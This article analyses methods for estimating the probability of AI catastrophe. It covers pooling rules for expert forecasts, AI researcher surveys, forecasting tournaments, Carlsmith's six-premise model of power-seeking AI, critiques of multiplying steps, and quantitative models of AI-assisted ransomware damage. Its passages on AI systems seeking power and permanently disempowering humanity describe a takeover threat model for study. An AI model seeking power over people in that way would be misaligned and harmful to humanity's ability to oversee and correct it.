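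*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which each expert has useful information. A monster is under one of two beds or in a third place. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and splits nearly all the probability between the other two places. Another looks under the second bed, also sees nothing and does likewise. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities still gives each bed a 25% chance, while the geometric mean of odds (generalised to three outcomes) gives the third place about 95%. The geometric mean fits the evidence better because an expert who has ruled out a place should be able to overrule one who hasn't looked there.

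The arithmetic mean is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the arithmetic mean's Brier score is never worse than the forecasters' average score.

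The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee. Suppose two forecasters say 50% and 99.99%, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.62. The geometric mean of their odds gives a forecast of 99%, which scores worse, at 0.98, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 75%, which scores better, at 0.56. Under a logarithmic score, though, the geometric mean is also never worse than the average forecaster. In that paper's tests on repeated forecasts by an AI system, the geometric mean of odds did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean of probabilities.

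Neither rule accounts for whether the experts share their evidence. Suppose two experts both say 10%, so any average of their answers is 10%. That is correct if they have seen the same evidence, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the geometric mean of odds is exact in this case. But if each started at 50% and found separate evidence against the event, the combined odds are 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 to 81, a probability of 1.2%. If each started at 1% and found separate evidence for the event, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, and together they raise the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%.

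*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves more generally that averaging uses forecasters' information inefficiently when they disagree. A common remedy is "extremising", which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1. Studies cited in *Every pooling rule has its world* found that it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But extremising always moves a forecast away from 50%, so it lowers every estimate of an unlikely catastrophe. With a factor of 1.5, the 3.2% in the table becomes 0.6%. If the experts started from a very low base rate, the analyst should move the estimate up instead.

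### Answers of 0% and 100%

The geometric mean of odds fails when any expert is certain. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, however many experts disagree, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If both occur, the result is undefined, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows a convention from earlier work and returns 50%.

This prevented Adamczewski from using the rule on the 2023 survey, where many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Many of the fitted curves also came so close to 0 or 1 that a computer couldn't distinguish them from those values, so the result would depend partly on rounding. Computers store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one, so they round an extremely high probability to 1 but keep an equally extreme low one above 0.

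An analyst can avoid the problem by winsorising, which means replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones, such as raising everything below 1% to 1%. Adamczewski found that the result depends heavily on the cut-off and rejected the method for a headline number, but he used it to show what the arithmetic mean implies. On this survey, the arithmetic mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that raises answers below 10% to 10% and lowers answers above 90% to 90%. It would be odd to distrust answers outside that range, because the survey asked half the respondents when the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

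### Extinction in the surveys

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely the long-run effects of machines that can do every task were to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5%, the same as in 2022, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Whether AI researchers appear to have become less worried therefore depends on which statistic is used. The share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so some of them probably did become less worried, even though the median stayed the same.

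The median can also change even when opinions hardly change. Three randomly chosen groups answered slightly different questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and period in the question | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 51% | 10% |
| Any future AI advances, within 100 years | 41% | 5% |

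Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction by that route can't be higher than the total. The gap between 47% and 51% could be due to chance. But because people tend to answer in round numbers, a shift of four percentage points across the halfway mark doubled the median.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends 5% as a robust lower bound on the median researcher's view. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure can't be due to worried people being keener to take part. This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample, but AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, since some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

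### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the risk of human extinction from several causes and try to persuade one another. Some were experts on those causes, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters for extinction from any cause by 2100. For extinction from AI, the median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

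Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted each person's estimate of AI extinction risk into an annual risk and pooled these in several ways. The last column shows the total risk from 2023 to 2100 if the annual risk stays constant.

| Pooling rule | Annual risk | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

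All three figures come from the same answers, but the highest is 22 times the lowest. Pooling the totals instead of the annual risks would bring the mean below 8.9%, another consequence of Jensen's inequality. Seven of the 163 answers were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo left out the zeros, assuming the forecasters meant something astronomically low. Including them would have made the geometric mean of odds zero.

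In forecasts over short periods, the mean can depend heavily on one person's answer. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million (0.0001%), but the highest answer was 10%, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. With 88 superforecasters, that answer alone raises the mean to at least 0.11%, more than 1,000 times the median.

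Differences between forecasters were far larger than differences between pooling rules. Among the nonzero forecasts of annual AI risk, the 95% quantile was 489,000 times the 5% quantile, so the pooled answer also depends on who is in the group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A pool with fewer such experts would probably have had a lower median.

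The format of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate of extinction risk was nearly six orders of magnitude below that of people who answered in percentages. Because the institute introduced the examples and the format together, we can't tell which caused the difference.

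If experts are equally suggestible, the 3% and 5% figures mean very little. AI Impacts doubts that they are, arguing that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or higher probabilities. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, but another commenter replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would change the estimates drastically. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers could settle the matter.

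The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done equally well overall. This gives analysts little reason to weight one group's forecasts more heavily than the other's. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though it offered prize money for persuading others.

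### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a strong professional at almost all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that most experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur ...".

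The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057, about seven years later than a headline that omits the condition would imply.

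The question also asked whether more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, not whether it would exist, and they might take years to agree. An earlier question caused more confusion. The institute had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panelists would say that a rapid scenario best matched reality. A panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", and so rules out a majority for it, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected to making respondents choose among only three scenarios.

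Pooling can't remove an error that most experts share. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These misses are in the same direction, which is some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median forecast.

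### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread probability over five levels of harm in the next five years. The headline result was that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes without new safeguards, compared with five if practical safeguards were adopted.

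According to a footnote, these probabilities are arithmetic means, so a minority of experts can push a risk above the 10% level. If 80% of a panel says 5% and the rest say 40%, the mean is 12% although the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% level a descriptive reference and warn that small changes to their definitions could move individual risks across it. The count of 18 is therefore much less stable than it sounds. The ranking of the risks probably depends less on the cut-off. Among the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9–26.4%). That interval reflects uncertainty about the panel's mean, not the range of the experts' views.

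The definition of a catastrophe is also broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. In the persuasion tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the experts' median estimate of the probability of one from any cause by 2100 was 20%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 21.5%, which is a mean, covers five years rather than nearly eighty, and includes large financial losses.

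## Multiplying steps to estimate the probability of catastrophe

Most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe give only the final number. The main alternative is to list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Readers can then see where the number came from and replace any step they disagree with. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy.

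### Carlsmith's six premises

The report estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 because they seek power in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. The report considers systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy.

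Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
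| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to above 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Fairly small increases would be enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, or from 40% to 46%) doubles the product.

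When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. An average of 46% per premise gives 1%, and an average of 86% gives 40%. Many people would find either average reasonable. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

Reviewers of the report disagreed far more than this. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability at 0.00002%. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put it at 77% and thought that was probably too low. Soares's estimate is almost four million times Thorstad's. If all six premises had the same probability, each would be about 8% to give Thorstad's estimate and about 96% to give Soares's.

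### What uncertainty does to a product

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, but he was plainly unsure of these numbers. An analyst could represent that uncertainty by replacing each number with a distribution. Whether this changes the answer much depends on which summary of the result the analyst reports.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. The analyst thinks that each step has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds, and that learning one of these values would say nothing about the others. The mean for each step is 0.5. Because the steps are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the product:

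mean of the product = 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

This is also the answer for an analyst who is certain that every step has a probability of exactly 0.5. The median is different.

| Steps with probability 0.8 | Probability of catastrophe | Chance of this case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 1.6% |

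The median is 0.4%, a quarter of the mean. The last two rows have a combined chance of 11% but contribute about two-thirds of the mean. Adding uncertainty while keeping the mean of each step the same has lowered the median and left the overall mean unchanged. An analyst who switches from single values to distributions and also starts reporting the median will appear to have found a lower risk.

The mean is the right summary of how likely the catastrophe is. If we drew six probabilities at random for each of 10,000 worlds and then ran each world through the steps, about 156 would end in catastrophe. Using the median, we would predict only 41.

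### The method from the Fermi paradox

AI risk analysts borrowed the use of distributions in this kind of calculation from the search for alien life. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations when they could have arisen around so many stars. Sandberg and colleagues tried to resolve it by simulating the Drake equation. When they used published estimates, 30% of the draws gave an expected number of civilisations below one.

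They then repeated the calculation with their own judgements of the scientific uncertainty, which is enormous for the origin of life. The mean was 27 million and the median 0.32. The chance of an expected number below one rose to 52%, so an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

This method estimates the probability that the galaxy has no civilisations, which the mean alone can't determine. If the expected number of civilisations is N, that probability is about e^(−N). Once N is large, the probability is practically zero, so increasing N further can't reduce it by much. Cases with a huge N therefore can't offset cases with a tiny N, even though the huge values dominate the mean.

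A probability of catastrophe is different because the product of the steps is already the probability of the event itself. Averaging that product over all cases gives the overall probability, so a 26% risk in one case enters the average in full, even if other cases have almost no risk.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates applied the method to Carlsmith's model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence is invented, and it gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

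The inputs came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that general AI had been invented, removed the 2070 deadline, and separated out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately misuse.

Bates first averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the averages, which gave 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the six answers. The headline result was 1.6%, and just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%. Bates concluded that the true risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought, because people reason badly about products of uncertain probabilities.

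The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 simulation runs was 9.65%. A reader commenting on the essay asked what multiplying the arithmetic means of the survey answers would give, without a simulation. The result was 9.74%, and gaps in the survey data probably explain the small difference. The simulation barely changed the mean because, when the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means.

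The estimate seemed to fall from 18.7% to 1.6% because the geometric mean of odds pushed the first figure up and the second down. The 18.7% was the product of six geometric means of odds, one for each question. For a single step, that statistic gives a lot of weight to people who are almost certain the step will happen. Answers of 50%, 99% and 99.9% have an arithmetic mean of 83% but a geometric mean of odds of 98%. The 1.6% came from applying the same statistic to the products. A product of six probabilities is rarely close to 100% and often close to zero, so the statistic then gives the most weight to the very low products.

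The result was also sensitive to outliers. Removing extreme answers, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Which mean to use

Commenters mainly argued over whether 1.6% or 9.65% was the better estimate. One of them, who worked at the foundation behind the contest but was not a judge, settled it with a hypothetical bet. Suppose you think your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, each equally likely, and someone offers you a bet that pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 to you on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which makes the bet look like a loss of about $11, so someone who relied on it would refuse such bets and give up money.

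Another commenter noticed that 7.6% of the essay's possible worlds had a risk above 35%. If the simulated runs represent ways the world might be, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so the total can't be 1.6%.

The geometric mean is often a good way to pool forecasts, so the best defence of using it here is that the runs represent forecasts rather than possible worlds. But a run that combines answers from six different respondents isn't a forecast that any of them made. Even with real forecasts, the result depends on whether pooling comes before or after multiplying. Pooling the answers to each question and then multiplying gives 18.7%, while multiplying each respondent's own answers and then pooling the products gives about 2.3%.

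Bates argued that readers should look at the whole distribution, and did not want to put much emphasis on 1.6%. That is good advice for some decisions. One example, from the comments, is a house that may have faulty wiring. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a bad electrician wired it. The risk of fire is 50% a year if so and 1% a year if not, which averages to about 10% a year. The average alone doesn't show that finding out who did the wiring would be worth a lot. Over five years, a constant 10% risk would give about a 41% chance of at least one fire, but the true chance is only about 21%, because most of the expected fires are in the few badly wired houses, which would burn repeatedly.

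For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the distribution helps if its different probabilities correspond to different situations and people could find out which one they are in. It is unclear whether the survey's distribution does this, because a respondent who thinks AI's safety is a matter of even chance and one who is torn between thinking AI almost certainly safe and almost certainly unsafe could both answer 50%.

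### Steps that share a cause

All of these calculations assume that the steps are independent. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when they are not.

Go back to the six steps that each have a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, and suppose one hidden fact, perhaps how hard it is to control advanced AI, sets all of them. Either every step has a probability of 0.8 or every step has a probability of 0.2. The mean is then:

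(0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶) / 2 ≈ 13%

This is more than eight times the 1.6% for independent steps, although the distribution for each step is the same. The steps can also be negatively related. People who see an AI cause a lot of damage may become more careful, which would make the next step less likely. If exactly three of the six steps always have the higher probability, the mean falls to 0.4%. Carefully choosing a distribution for every step therefore only narrows the mean to between 0.4% and 13%.

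For two steps, the effect is easy to calculate:

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

In the example, the covariance can be at most 0.09, which would raise the mean for two steps from 0.25 to 0.34, or by about a third. The effect compounds with each further step.

The survey answers seem to be correlated. Bates's simulation, which mixed answers from different people, gave an arithmetic mean of 9.65%, while multiplying each person's own six answers gives an average of about 17.3%. Respondents who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others, and the random mixing removed that pattern. Whether the simulation should have kept it is debatable, because the pattern may reflect real connections between the steps or only that some people are more pessimistic than others.

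Correlation matters in the same way when humanity has several chances to survive. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which a catastrophe happens only if every layer of protection fails. Grossi argues that, for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears because of how the layers are related.

Correlation mattered less in the Fermi calculation. Sandberg and colleagues examined two possible sources of it, life spreading between stars and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects.

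Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities deals with this problem in principle. The probability that six events all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, however closely related they are. But the person giving the probabilities has to update after each step. In the example with one hidden fact, the first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the dangerous case becomes more likely, and the second step has a probability of 68%. The remaining four have probabilities of 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. These six numbers multiply to 13%, the correct answer, while someone who forgets to update would give 50% for every step and get 1.6%.

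### The multiple-stage objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people nearly always make this mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

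Yudkowsky identified three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. They fail to update on the earlier stages having happened, and even those who try don't update enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing one. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer to assign moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

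The example with the hidden fact fits Silver's forecast fairly well. Someone who thought Trump was equally likely to be a weak candidate, with a 20% chance at each stage, or a strong one, with an 80% chance, would also have given him a 50% chance at the first stage. But they would have given him a 13% chance of winning the nomination and, after four successes, a 64% chance of passing the remaining two stages. One surprising election doesn't prove that a method is bad, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

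Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely as the one he had modelled. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter on the post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions down this way.

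Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's report. Someone who tries to be suitably uncertain will give each premise a probability of around one half, so the estimated probability of catastrophe will be about 12.5% with three premises and 1.5% with six. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but that version has the same bias because humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. Soares thought the better check was an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% produces a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these were not his own numbers.

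Carlsmith accepted some of this in his replies to Soares. He agreed that analysts should look for common causes and make them premises in their own right. But he argued that some claims do require several things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought AI catastrophe needed at least two separate steps and probably three. He also pointed out that the survival argument works only if humanity needs all three things on the list, and the chance of that is clearly below 100%. For instance, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

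Carlsmith and Bates provide some evidence on whether adding steps lowers people's estimates. Carlsmith produced a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. This is a weak test, because he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. Bates's survey is more worrying. When it asked for the probability of catastrophe directly, the answers pooled to 23.2%, using the geometric mean of odds. Bates compared this with the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers to each step and judged the responses consistent. But multiplying each respondent's own answers and pooling the products gives only about 2.3%, a tenth of what the same people said when asked directly. A few very low answers may account for much of the gap, though the gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict.

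### Missing routes and missing steps

Multiplying the steps counts only the catastrophes in which every step occurs, so Carlsmith described his estimate as a lower bound. It would leave out, for example, a catastrophe caused by a dangerous system that someone built out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. If half of all power-seeking catastrophes didn't satisfy all of his premises, the total would be about 10% instead of 5%. Carlsmith replied to Soares that he doesn't think the share is close to half, because almost any story of AI takeover involves most of the premises.

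In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objected to the report's framing, which he thinks may lead readers to estimates that are too low. The report's question is how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, whereas he would ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high. If the analyst forgets a requirement that has a 50% chance of being met, the product is twice as high as it should be. Carlsmith warned that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide such requirements.

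Listing many routes to disaster can inflate an estimate too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose an analyst lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the combined chance should be under 10%.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a discussion of a version of Carlsmith's model. The participants thought his breakdown leaned towards optimism, but that one that leaned towards pessimism would be no better. They recommended balancing the two and giving evidence from outside the model as much weight as the model itself.

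The estimate also depends on how the catastrophe is defined. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* notes that a narrow definition moves some risks into another category and makes the estimate look reassuringly small. Carlsmith's 5% excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause using AI, which other researchers have modelled separately.

### Probabilities without a model

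In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He judged the risk from current models to be low. His extinction figure was a personal estimate and was not calculated from a published list of steps.

Hubinger's estimate and Carlsmith's revised estimate are both 10%, but they cover different periods and outcomes. If the risk is spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Carlsmith's 10% between 2022 and 2070 is about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, while Carlsmith's also includes futures in which people survive without power.

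A personal estimate avoids the multiple-stage problem and can draw on knowledge that is hard to divide into steps. But nobody else can check it or find out which part they disagree with. Carlsmith's "above 10%" also has this weakness, since he didn't say which premises had changed.

The three-premise version shows how useful the steps can be, even for people who distrust the product.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
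|---|---|---|---|
| Building the systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 5% | 77% | 17 |

On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the disagreement is about the last premise and less than a tenth is about when the technology will arrive. Two people who gave only their overall estimates, 5% and 77%, might have argued about timelines instead.

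Some critics think that neither kind of number should influence policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, though it does not object to forecasting as research. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of methods for estimating existential risks, found no single best method but recommended wider use of the Delphi technique and other structured ways of questioning experts. It also found that people who study these risks often repeat poorly conducted estimates when better ones are available.

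## Simulated models of harm from AI misuse

Some harms are easier to estimate than extinction because versions of them already happen. Cybercrime has victims, ransoms and repair bills, so analysts can estimate the damage it does in a year without AI and then ask how much AI adds. Two papers from December 2025 attempt this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors:

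expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

### A baseline without AI

The most detailed scenario is ransomware, in which criminals lock and steal a company's data and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees.

| Factor, without AI | 5% quantile | Most likely | 95% quantile |
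|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

An attempted attack succeeds only if every step works, and multiplying the best guesses for each step's probability gives a 6.4% chance of success. Multiplying all four factors gives $102 million a year.

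Several of these inputs come from guesses. Murray and colleagues considered three estimates for the number of attempts: 150 based on how much work a group can handle, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a group needs to be paid. They chose 200, giving most weight to the lowest. Choosing 350 would raise the estimated damage to about $179 million.

They checked the result against the total that ransomware victims pay. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, the total would be about $600 million a year, and one firm estimated that victims actually paid $813 million in 2024. The comparison gives some support to the modelled ransoms, but it doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the modelled damage. The method paper also describes a test of expert review, in which Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities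 they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

No data link an AI model's test scores to the success of real crimes, so the risk models rely on judgement for that link. They use two benchmarks, Cybench, which contains hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, estimators saw a task from one of the benchmarks and had to assume it was the hardest one an AI could solve. They then estimated the factor's value if criminals had full access to that AI.

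Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, made estimates for the ransomware scenario in a two-round Delphi study. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The process was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied estimates for all nine scenarios, answering as five invented experts.

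To find the risk from an actual AI model, the analyst must then place it on the scale of tasks. This is awkward because a model can solve hard tasks and fail easier ones. The best BountyBench agent had solved five of the 47 tasks, those ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Counting up from the easiest task, they could include 14 tasks before the sum of the ranks exceeded 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder. It had solved only two of them. Counting solved tasks would have placed the agent at 5, and using the hardest task it solved would have placed it at 41. The ranking is also uncertain, because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty and a language model had to create one.

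### Fitting and sampling

The next step turns each estimate into a distribution. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, a type of beta distribution with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The method paper mentions lognormal and gamma distributions as alternatives, but it uses only the beta family, for simplicity and because bounded distributions exclude impossible values. The bounds can also exclude values that are possible. For example, a PERT distribution fitted to the baseline range for the number of attackers has a maximum of about 70 groups, while a lognormal with the same 5% and 95% quantiles gives a 0.7% chance of more than 100. The bounds matter more for damage, where Murray and colleagues expect rare, enormous losses to contribute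 much of the harm. They recommend modelling these losses separately.

Each of the simulation's 100,000 runs picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic across factors. Bates's simulation of AI catastrophe lost this by mixing respondents.

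Other connections between factors are mostly missing. Experts do estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step worked, and a single benchmark score can affect several factors at once. But the simulated number of attackers doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect it to.

The simulation also leaves out random variation from year to year. Each run produces an average yearly damage, so the spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about that average. For ransomware, random variation makes little difference to the total because the baseline has more than 100 successful attacks a year. An attack on a power grid, by contrast, might have an expected damage of $100 million a year because it has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Most years would then have no damage,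 which a government preparing for the attack would need to know.

### Results for current and stronger AI

The table shows the ransomware results based on the language model's estimates. "Current" AI means the best models of October 2025. "Saturated" means an AI that can solve the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks. Today's models are probably closer to "saturated" than to "current".

| Setting | 5% quantile | Mode | 95% quantile |
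|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated AI | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With current AI, the 95% quantile of damage is about 200 times the 5% quantile. The effect of moving from current to saturated AI depends on the statistic: damage rises 3.4-fold at the 5% quantile, 1.9-fold at the mode and 1.7-fold at the 95% quantile. The mode is also a poor indicator of expected damage. A lognormal distribution with the same quantiles as the current setting would have a mean of about $450 million.

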